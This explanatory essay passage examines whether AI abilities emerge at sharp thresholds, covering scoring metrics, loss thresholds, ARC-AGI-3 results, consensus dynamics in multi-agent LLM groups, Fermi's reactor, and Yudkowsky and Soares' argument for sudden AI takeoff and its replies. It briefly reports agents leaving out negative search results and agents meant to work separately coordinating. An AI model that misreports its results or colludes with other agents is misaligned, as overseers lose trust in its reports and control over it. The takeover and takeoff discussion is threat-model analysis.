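Counting wrong tokens gives a smoother curve, but it isn't always the better measure, because a program with one wrong token may not run. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that in many practical and policy settings, people care about an all-or-nothing score. The steep curve is the relevant one for those tasks. For someone who needs a correct 20-token answer, a model that succeeds 82% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 12% of the time, even if accuracy on individual tokens improved gradually.

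A forecaster can still extend the smooth measure and convert the result, but the conversion magnifies any uncertainty. If the next model will get between 93% and 97% of tokens right, it will get between 23% and 54% of 20-token answers fully right.

### Thresholds that remain under graded scoring

Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain with the metric argument, because the answer is a single letter and small errors can't compound over many tokens. Wei and colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation, since many of their examples were classification tasks, even though they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance.

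Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the best evidence for a real threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against each model's average training loss instead of its size or compute. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores.

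On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The value 2.2 is specific to this setup, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

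Du and colleagues then replaced right-or-wrong marking on the two exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This graded measure also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. They did not repeat this check on the maths problems, where answers need several correct steps, so compounding errors could still explain the flat start there.

Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options. It improved even before the threshold, but a lower Brier score doesn't always mean that a model is better at identifying the right answer. If a model gives 70% to a random option of a four-option question and 10% to each of the others, its average score is 1.02. If it gives 25% to every option, its score falls to 0.75, although it is still only guessing. The models Du and colleagues trained scored no better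 than 0.75 until the threshold.

This weakens one of the earlier experiments, in which Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in scores for Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they switched from multiple-choice grades to Brier scores. Some of the smooth improvement in Brier scores could have come from larger models guessing less confidently. Snell and colleagues also found that the threshold remained on MMLU and on a commonsense test when they scored models by probability. The evidence now favours a real threshold on at least some multiple-choice tests, though all of it comes from models much weaker than today's.

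### One training run per size

Most scaling charts show a single training run at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. Depending on the seed, the same task could produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

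As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Training only one model at each size can therefore be misleading. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, even though nothing special happens at the size where it appears. In another set of runs, the switch could appear at a different size.

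The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues also used a graded measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so scoring does not explain them. They did find one abrupt change as network size increased. Successful runs first appeared when networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer, and the two clusters were immediately distinct. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger, so a chart showing one run per size would have overestimated the minimum size.

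Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around or above that level. The larger model needed fewer questions. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so these results provide little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge. They also don't show how much complete training runs of a large model would vary.

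### Predicting a threshold in advance

A sudden rise can still be predictable. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. More examples shift the threshold further. They write E(D) for the pretraining loss at which models start to beat chance after fine-tuning on D examples, and fit

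E(D) = b · (log D)^α + C

where b, α and C are constants. To predict when models will manage the task without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested the method on four benchmarks, using versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, saved at different points in training. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones. At a loss of about 2 nats, this is an error of 5%, which is how much Kaplan and colleagues estimate loss falls when the number of parameters doubles. In some cases the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. If compute grows 4.2 times a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest models, that would give a little under a year's warning.

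Snell and colleagues already knew where the thresholds were, because larger open models had passed them. Their method also requires a test and training examples for the ability, so forecasters can't use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. But it does separate abruptness from unpredictability, which Wei and colleagues had combined. An ability can appear abruptly and still be predictable if forecasters use more information than the flat scores of smaller models.

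### How these jumps differ from physical transitions

Even a real jump may not be a phase transition. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that language models have distinct phases. In physics, a control parameter is usually a single quantity, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of these charts combines model size, training and a huge body of structured text. They also argue, as came up with grokking, that a jump in accuracy doesn't prove internal reorganisation. For example, a program can fail until its last line is written and then work, without any collective change among its parts.

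Du and colleagues' results partly address the objection about scale, because the loss alone predicted the scores of models trained on the same text. Their curve also has the bend of a continuous transition. In a strict transition, though, the bend would sharpen as models grow, and there is no sign of this because the points for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fall on the same curve. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found resemble the two states of a first-order transition, but nobody has shown that the change becomes sharper in larger systems. Researchers also haven't traced most benchmark jumps to an internal change like the formation of induction heads.

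Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network's abilities come from cooperation among many simple units, as in other complex systems, and that people arguing about metrics miss this. He also considers it practically impossible to predict when a given ability will appear. He may be right about how abilities form, but the results of Snell and colleagues are evidence against his claim about prediction, at least for abilities that people can already test.

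### ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve every game. In the report's April revision, the best score of any leading model at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The September score comes from the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), whose scores the foundation treats as like-for-like.

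Within six months the best score on the benchmark went from almost nothing to well over half, which is a large and real improvement however the scores are plotted. But three scores do not show whether the underlying progress was abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that winning a game took 20 correct decisions in a row. The three scores would then mean success rates of 77%, 94% and 98% per decision, which looks like steady improvement.

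The scores don't even show whether progress sped up over the summer, because that depends on the scale:

| Scale | Change per month, March to 24 July | Change per month, 24 July to 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Score | up 7 points | up 24 points |
| −ln(score), as in the all-or-nothing formula | down 31% | down 50% |
| Odds, score / (1 − score) | multiplied by 3.0 | multiplied by 2.7 |

On the ordinary scale, the rate of progress more than tripled. On the second scale it rose less, and in terms of odds it fell slightly. The three numbers give no reason to prefer one scale over the others.

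They also come from three models by two developers, and a newer model may differ from an older one in size, training method, data and preparation for this kind of task. The chart is therefore not enough to identify a control parameter, let alone its critical value.

The harness made a large difference too. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% on the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it as it works. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the test set-up. A chart that joined March's 0.50% to September's 99.9% would show a jump that came partly from a better model and partly from different software.

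To find out how abrupt the improvement was, someone would have to test a series of models from one family, or saved versions of one model in training, several times each on the Standard harness. They would also need a graded measure of progress within each game.

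## Thresholds in how groups of AI agents reach agreement

The magnet is a better model for a group of AI agents than for a single network, because a group has separate units, each with a few possible states, and researchers can measure how strongly the units influence one another. In these experiments, each agent is a copy of a language model. Its prompt describes other agents' answers, and its own answer then goes into other agents' prompts.

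### The majority force

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested whether a group of AI agents can agree on an arbitrary choice. Each agent supports one of two letters, k or z, and the group starts evenly split. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it which letter every other agent currently supports, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier steps and does not see its own previous answer. A round has as many steps as there are agents, so each agent answers about once per round. Language models often prefer one letter to the other, so the researchers kept swapping the letters at random to cancel the preference.

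Let m be the average opinion, counting one letter as +1 and the other as −1. For nine of the ten models they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first letter was close to

P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(βm)]

which is the magnet's response curve. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0 an agent ignores the list and in effect tosses a coin. If 60% of the others support a letter, an agent chooses it 60% of the time at β = 1 and 77% of the time at β = 3. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

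Since every agent sees every other, the mean-field equation m = tanh(βm) applies to a large group. The critical value β = 1 follows mathematically from the tanh curve. The experiment shows that language models follow a curve of this shape, and it measures β for each model.

With 50 agents and a limit of ten rounds, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach it before the limit.

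### A group of fifty

A majority force just above 1 gives the group a lasting majority, but unanimity takes more. Suppose all the others agree. The next agent still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is close to e^(−2β) when β is large. In a group of N agents, about N · e^(−2β) would then dissent in a round. This number falls to one when

β = (ln N) / 2

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations around the majority. Above the threshold, ordinary fluctuations are enough for the last dissenters to join the majority, and the time to full agreement grows only as the logarithm of N. Below it, full agreement requires a rare fluctuation, and the time grows exponentially with N.

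For 50 agents the threshold is 1.96. The response curve also determines exactly how long an evenly split group of 50 takes, on average, to become unanimous:

| Majority force β | Expected dissenters per round if the rest agree | Average rounds until all 50 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | about 3,800 |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 94 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 |

(With no majority force at all, the average wait would be more than 20 trillion rounds.)

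Suppose each new version of a model follows the majority a little more strongly than the last. With the experiment's ten-round limit, a group of 50 would almost never agree at β = 1 and would nearly always agree at β = 3. Someone who recorded only whether groups agreed would see a long run of failures followed by a long run of successes, even if β had risen at a constant rate.

The waiting time falls smoothly through β = 1.96, though, and De Marzo and colleagues describe this threshold as a crossover. The threshold rises without limit as groups grow, so an infinitely large group has no such threshold. At β = 2, a group of 500 would have about eleven dissenters at any moment, and they would almost never all switch by chance at once. The phase transition in the strict sense is at β = 1, where a lasting majority first appears, and a chart of full agreement would not show it.

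### How large a group can agree

De Marzo and colleagues also found that β depends on the group size, N, and that for most of the models it fell once the group was large enough. The threshold rises with N, so the two meet at some size, which they call the critical group size. They put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

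In a separate simulation, researchers gave 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B a series of decisions to make, and split the group whenever its members disagreed. The groups kept shrinking until they were small enough to stay together. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

The critical size rises roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, the collection of exam questions. This may partly follow from the formula for the majority force, β, which equals (ln N)/2 at the critical size N. That gives 1.70 for Llama 3 70B and 3.45 for GPT-4 Turbo, so β roughly doubles between the two models while the critical size grows 33-fold. Each increase of 0.35 in β doubles the size of group that can agree, so if β rose linearly with MMLU scores, the critical size would rise exponentially.

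The relation is too loose for a forecaster to rely on. The fit excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lies far above the line. GPT-4o's critical size is less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, although the GPT-4o version tested is a month newer. De Marzo and colleagues also compare their results with the roughly 200 personal relationships one person can maintain, but maintaining relationships has little in common with reading a list of letters.

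Researchers disagree about why β falls in large groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributes the fall to a limit in perception. Agents reliably followed a 75% majority at every group size, but they became worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation but found no major loss of accuracy when they asked models only to count, so they attribute the fall to the social wording of the task. Both findings could be right if a model counts well when asked to count and less carefully when asked for an opinion. The critical sizes in the two papers are not comparable, because *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* defines the critical size as the point where β falls to 1, not to (ln N)/2.

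### Newer models, with biases

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured nine others, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They also replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opposing positions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models have preferences about most of these, so the response curve needs a second parameter:

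P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

An agent with a bias of h = 0.1 behaves as if the majority for the first position were 0.1 larger than it is. Here h is inside the bracket, so it equals the magnet's h from earlier divided by β. The curve fitted almost all combinations of model and topic.

The researchers varied group size from 20 to 500 for three of these models. The majority force stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew, whereas it had fallen in most of the older models. If this holds for other new models, the limit caused by a weakening majority force has disappeared. A limit on unanimity would remain, because the threshold rises with N and reaches a constant β at N = e^(2β), which is about 400 agents for β = 3.

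With a bias, the theory predicts the same jumps and hysteresis as in the magnet. A group can stay on the side its members are biased against if β is above 1 and the bias, h, is too weak to trigger the jump. The limit for h is 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.43 at β = 3, so a majority can override a larger bias when agents conform more strongly. The bias was within the limit on more than 60% of topics for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

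One of those topics, for Gemma 3 27B, was how to classify gender. Groups of 50 agents that started evenly split always ended on the same side. When 70% started on the other side, some groups stayed there, and when 90% did, nearly all stayed. On energy, groups of the same model always ended up favouring renewables, however they started. The researchers also took 20 random topics for each model and started groups with 95% on the disfavoured side. The predicted limit correctly separated the topics where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured one.

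To look for hysteresis, they added agents with fixed opinions to the 50 ordinary ones. They started with 30 fixed agents on one side, moved step by step to 30 on the other, and then reversed the sequence. The ordinary agents held their position for many steps and then switched abruptly, at a different point in each direction. Across models and topics, the switching points scattered around the predicted values, but their averages followed the prediction closely.

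This is the best evidence so far that groups of AI agents can have real first-order jumps. The theory's inputs, β and h, come from the answers of single agents, but the switches happen in the group, so the test could easily have failed. However, the researchers ran the sweeps only with groups of 50 and did not check whether the switch sharpens in larger groups. The parameters also depend on the wording of the prompt. Five versions of the instructions all gave the same type of curve, but for some topics, changing the wording could move a group across the limit.

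### Agreement without influence

A group can also agree without its members influencing one another. If every agent has the same strong preference, they will all give the same answer, and a chart of their agreement will look the same as if they had converged by influencing one another. De Nobili tried to distinguish agreement caused by shared preference from agreement caused by influence.

He placed agents on a square grid, where each one sees only its four neighbours and answers yes or no. The quantity he varied was the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. He ran three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 mini and Mistral 7B. All three showed a peak in susceptibility at some temperature, and the peak grew with the grid, which is what a phase transition would produce. In the Ising magnet, the height of the peak grows as the side of the grid to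 the power 1.75. The measured exponents were:

| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| Phi-4 mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 |

Phi's exponent matches the magnet's exactly. On this evidence alone, a physicist might have concluded that Phi agents undergo the same transition as iron.

De Nobili then looked at how individual agents had answered. Let k be the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no, J the influence of each neighbour and h the agent's own bias. He fitted

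ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2(h + J·k)

where P is the probability of a yes. For Phi, J was close to zero at every temperature, so its agents hardly reacted to their neighbours. Llama was the only model with clear coupling, J ≈ 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its bias there was about 2.8. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all disagreed with its preferred answer would still have given that answer 94% of the time.

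He concludes that the apparent transition was a crossover. As the temperature rises, randomness overcomes the shared bias, and each agent stops giving its preferred answer, more or less independently of the others. Agreement among such agents is no more informative than getting the same answer from one of them several times.

The exponents are the weaker part of his evidence. Coincidence, his explanation for Phi, does not account for the growth of the susceptibility peak with grid size, because agents that ignore each other should produce a peak that stays the same size. For Mistral, the growth may come from the way he combined the runs. He swapped the meanings of yes and no in half of them to cancel the bias, and near the peak Mistral's alignment was about 1.0 in one half and 0.5 in the other. Pooling two such sets produces a susceptibility proportional to the number of agents even if nothing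 fluctuates within a run. On his largest grid, that susceptibility would be between 64 and 77, close to the peak of about 80 that he reports. His conclusion about influence is unaffected, because it comes from the individual answers.

The two groups of experiments conflict less than they appear to. De Marzo and colleagues had tried "yes" and "no" as opinion names in their 2025 experiments, but the preference for "yes" was so strong that swapping the names no longer gave the usual curve, so they chose neutral letters. De Nobili also used smaller models and showed each agent four neighbours instead of the whole group. Language models can follow a majority, but whether they do depends on the model, the options and the prompt. A forecaster who sees agents agree would need to know how they answer when the others disagree with them.

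### Searching together

Unlike an arbitrary choice, most useful work has a right answer. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, looked for a threshold in tasks where 40 agents search for a hidden solution. The control parameter, d, is the number of other agents with which each agent shares its test results.

Each agent keeps a list of partial solutions. In every round each one that survives branches into two by adding another guess, so wrong candidates multiply unless test results eliminate them. If one shared result rules out a given wrong candidate with probability q, the number of wrong candidates changes each round by a factor of about

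2 · (1 − q)^d

With q = 0.1, sharing with six others gives a factor of 1.06 and the wrong candidates slowly take over, while sharing with seven gives 0.96 and they die out. In the actual theory, q changes from round to round. Once only the right candidate is left, the search has ended in what physicists call an absorbing state, meaning one that a system can't leave.

Zheng and colleagues used three tasks: an artificial puzzle, finding a hidden configuration of an aircraft collision-avoidance program, and identifying which forces appear in an equation of motion. Simple rule-based agents matched the predicted thresholds closely, although on the equation task the measured values were 17% too high on average. They then used four language models, the newest of which was GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the critical number of partners, with the range across the four models:

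| Task | Predicted | Results shared automatically | Agents decide what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzle | 6.1 | 6.4–6.9 | 7.1–16.0 |
| Software configuration | 10.9 | 10.1–12.9 | 12.9–29.2 |
| Equation of motion | 6.1 | 8.2–11.0 | 8.5–17.1 |

When a program passed on every result, the theory did well on the first two tasks and poorly on the third. When agents chose what to report, they often left out results, especially negative ones. The threshold then rose, in some cases to more than twice the prediction. The increase was larger for models that reported less.

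When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Luna, the agents came no closer to the theory, and the critical number of partners stayed about the same or went up. The agents increasingly picked the same promising guesses, so on the software task they tested an average of 11 different ones instead of 26, and their reports to one another became redundant. Individually, they were at least as likely to find the answer. Improving each agent can therefore make the group need more communication, which a chart of individual test scores would not show.

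Zheng and colleagues also note that a search with a limited number of rounds has only a smooth crossover, not a sharp threshold. They measured outcomes at 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 partners and interpolated between them. Two of the three predicted values fall between 0 and 8 partners, so the data can't show how abruptly the outcome changes there.

### Conventions in pairs

Agents in a large system will rarely see what everyone else is doing. In the naming game, a standard model of how groups settle on a word, each agent meets one partner at a time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two words. Two random agents each choose a word, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they don't. The prompt lists an agent's last five encounters but doesn't mention a wider group.

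Querying a language model for every move in a group of thousands would cost too much, so the researchers ran the simulations from a table. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 possible memories, and the table lists the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory. Running the models directly gave very similar results.

Almost all groups agreed on one of the two words. In small groups, either word could win, because whichever got ahead early spread quickly. As groups grew, one word won more often until it won every time. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups of four increasing sizes settled on the favoured word in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

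The magnet behaves the same way, since the bias needed to settle its direction shrinks as the number of units grows. The change in the naming game also gets sharper as the system grows, which is a strict test that few of the AI results in earlier sections pass.

However, a single agent's preference often does not show which way a group will lean. Before their first encounter, agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of 24 settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. A group's lean comes from how its model responds to the memory of past encounters. For another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Large Llama groups were also the main exceptions to agreement, since they often failed to settle on a word for two of the pairs.

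Larger groups therefore became more predictable in these experiments, but in the 2025 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues they became unable to agree. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in De Marzo's experiments saw the whole group, while agents in these experiments saw only one partner at a time. So adding agents could have opposite effects on two systems built from the same model, depending on what each agent can see.

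The randomness of the answers matters too, in ways that differ between models. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, had 150 agents choose among 10,000 words. One agent proposes a word and the other accepts or refuses it. If it accepts, both forget all their other words, and if it refuses, it adds the new word to its list. An ideal listener accepts a word exactly when it already knows it. Language models make mistakes in both directions, so let π be the probability that a listener accepts a word it knows and φ the probability that it accepts one it does not. For a group choosing between two remaining words, they derive the condition

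3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

for agreement to grow. The ideal listener has π = 1 and φ = 0, which gives 2. Llama 3.1 8B at the highest randomness starts at about π = 0.55 and φ = 0.5, which gives −0.35, and its groups do stay disordered for a long time. They still agree eventually, because φ falls as the same words become familiar to everyone.

The condition works less well for the third model, Phi-3. At the highest randomness, π was about 0.30 and φ at most 0.05, so the group narrowly failed the condition, but it agreed quickly. At the lowest randomness, π was about 0.75 and φ near zero, so the group easily met the condition, but it had still not agreed after 175,000 interactions. Its agents had each collected more than 30 words, which they then had to discard. The formula may indicate which way such a group moves, but it is little help in predicting how long the group takes.

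### What it takes to overturn a convention

Researchers usually measure the stability of a group's convention by its critical mass, the share of members who must commit to an alternative before the rest follow. An experiment with people put this share at 25%, but it may not be the same for every group.

Among AI agents, the share of committed members needed to change a group's convention is not constant. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured it for every pair among eight emotion words, in both directions, with four open models, using a mean-field calculation for large groups that was checked against simulations. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, replacing one word with another took 3% of the agents, and switching back took more than 63%. For a different pair, the two figures were 21% and 29%. Some conventions changed without any committed agents, and others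 held however many there were. With Llama, neither word was stable in some pairs, so the group never settled.

The critical mass therefore depends on which convention is being replaced and which is replacing it. It also varied with group size before levelling off in large groups. A forecaster who measured it for one pair of conventions, in one model, with a few dozen agents could not assume that the figure applied to other cases. Since the critical mass can be as low as zero, a long-lasting convention isn't necessarily stable, because the agents may not have encountered the alternative that would displace it.

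### Simple tasks and identical agents

Apart from the search experiments, all of this evidence comes from tasks with one-word answers, no consequences and little or no memory. Agents that write code or negotiate exchange long messages, pursue goals and remember much more, and nobody has shown that a single β describes them. Agents have also coordinated outside the laboratory. Flint and colleagues note in their introduction that, in 2026, agents meant to work separately were found coordinating within days.

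The choice of models also limits these findings. Many of the models are small and open, because a single study can need a huge number of answers (De Nobili used about a billion). The commercial models are mostly cheaper versions, and De Marzo and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting. None of these experiments used a current flagship such as GPT-6 Astra. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model usually had the stronger majority force, but the difference was pronounced in only one of three comparisons, so extending this pattern to much larger models would be a guess.

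Finally, every group consisted of copies of one model, apart from the agents with fixed answers. Real systems will mix models and replace them over time. For mixed groups in which everyone sees everyone else, mean-field theory predicts that a lasting majority appears when the average β passes 1, because the average response to a small imbalance m is m times the average β. Suppose that old agents have β = 0.6 and new ones β = 1.8, with no bias. If operators gradually replace the old agents, the group crosses the critical point when a third of its members are new. Unanimity would take much longer, because each old agent would still dissent from a unanimous group 23% of the time. These experiments tested neither prediction.

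## Feedback that becomes self-sustaining at a threshold

A group of agents crosses its critical point when each round of responses starts to enlarge a small majority instead of shrinking it. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

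Feedback matters even when k is below 1. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each of them starts a short chain. A source of S neutrons per generation therefore builds up to a steady level of

S · (1 + k + k² + …) = S / (1 − k)

*Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*, a section of a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, gives the example of a source that emits 1,000 neutrons a second. Below k = 1, where k is the multiplication factor, the neutron level settles at the source divided by 1 − k. That is 2,500 a second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. The amplification is 100-fold at k = 0.99 and 1,000-fold at k = 0.999. Above k = 1 there is no steady level, and the neutrons multiply exponentially even without the source. A weakly biased magnet follows the same formula below its critical point, with the bias as the source and β in place of k.

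### How Fermi's team forecast the critical size

In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, by stacking layers of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in them. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rose with every layer. The team needed to know in advance which layer would take k past 1. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They used this activity, A, as their neutron count.

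A is hard to extrapolate because it goes to infinity at the critical size. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains that the experimenters instead plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. If k would be exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile of the same materials, A should grow as R², so R²/A should stay constant. If k would be greater than 1, A grows faster and R²/A falls, reaching zero at the critical size. The table uses measurements from Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. The growth rates and the forecasts in the last column are calculated from those measurements. Each forecast comes from a straight line through two successive values of R²/A.

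| Layers | Activity A | Growth in A per layer since the row above | R²/A | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 13% | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 11% | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 13% | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 22% | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 41% | 9.5 | 56 |

Up to layer 45, A would have looked close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Extending that line gives an activity of about 5,500 at layer 57 and no threshold. But Fermi found that R²/A reached zero at about layer 56, and the pile was past its critical size at layer 57. The early forecasts from R²/A all predicted a threshold, though they placed it up to eight layers too low, an error on the safe side.

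The team knew from theory what to plot, but not exactly when the pile would become critical. Their estimates of k from smaller experiments had been too low, and the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was complete, using measurements on the pile itself. Reactor operators still use a similar method, described in DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*. As they withdraw the control rods, they plot an earlier neutron count divided by the current one, and this ratio falls to zero as k approaches 1.

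On 2 December the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step the count rose and then levelled off, until the last one, when it kept rising. With all the absorbers out, k was only about 1.0006, and the count doubled roughly once a minute. Growth was slow partly because a small share of the neutrons come out some time after the atom splits. With a rod one centimetre from its critical position, doubling took about four hours, so a few minutes of data would not have shown whether the pile was above or below the threshold.

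### The argument from thresholds to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply the chain reaction to AI in an online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A quantity can rise smoothly while its effects do not. METR's time horizons have followed an exponential for years, which might seem reassuring. But k also moves smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and nothing new happens to the individual neutrons at that point.
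2. Intelligence has had at least one threshold of this kind. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by the standards of evolution.
3. If this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI. The missing piece might be long-term memory, continuous learning, or the ability to build better AI.
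4. Nobody knows where the thresholds are. The next one might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should not wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything, because there may be little time left by then. They also say that their main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on thresholds, only on AI continuing to improve, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people.

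The argument that a smooth trend can precede a surprise is sound, and the activity of the Chicago pile is a good example. But it shows only that a surprise is possible, since an exponential trend in time horizons is just as compatible with there being no threshold ahead. The analogy also leaves out that people who measured the right ratio in the pile had clear warning.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with chimpanzees. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has replied that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for culture or technology. On his account, human ability rose sharply when evolution began to select for something it had not selected for before, whereas AI developers pursue useful abilities all the time and would find the easy gains early. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better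 at accumulating culture?* argues that evolution is short-sighted because it favours whatever helps an animal reproduce now, and culture does not bring benefits that quickly.

This reply assumes that developers find the simple changes. Richard Ngo examines it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and ends up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, a conclusion he calls speculative. The architecture behind today's chatbots dates only from 2017, which is some evidence that developers can miss a simple change for years.

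The example of brain size applies poorly to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That growth equals five or six successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The models became far more useful, but no single increase gave one of them a lead that its competitors could not match. Much of the human advantage also lies in knowledge that groups have accumulated over generations, and language models start with a large part of it because they train on human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

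Nobody knows where the thresholds are, which is a reason to prepare early. This is also the biggest difference from Chicago, where Fermi had a number that had to cross 1 and a way to measure how close it was. Nobody has such a number for intelligence in general, so no observation to date could show whether a threshold is near.

### The case for a continuous takeoff

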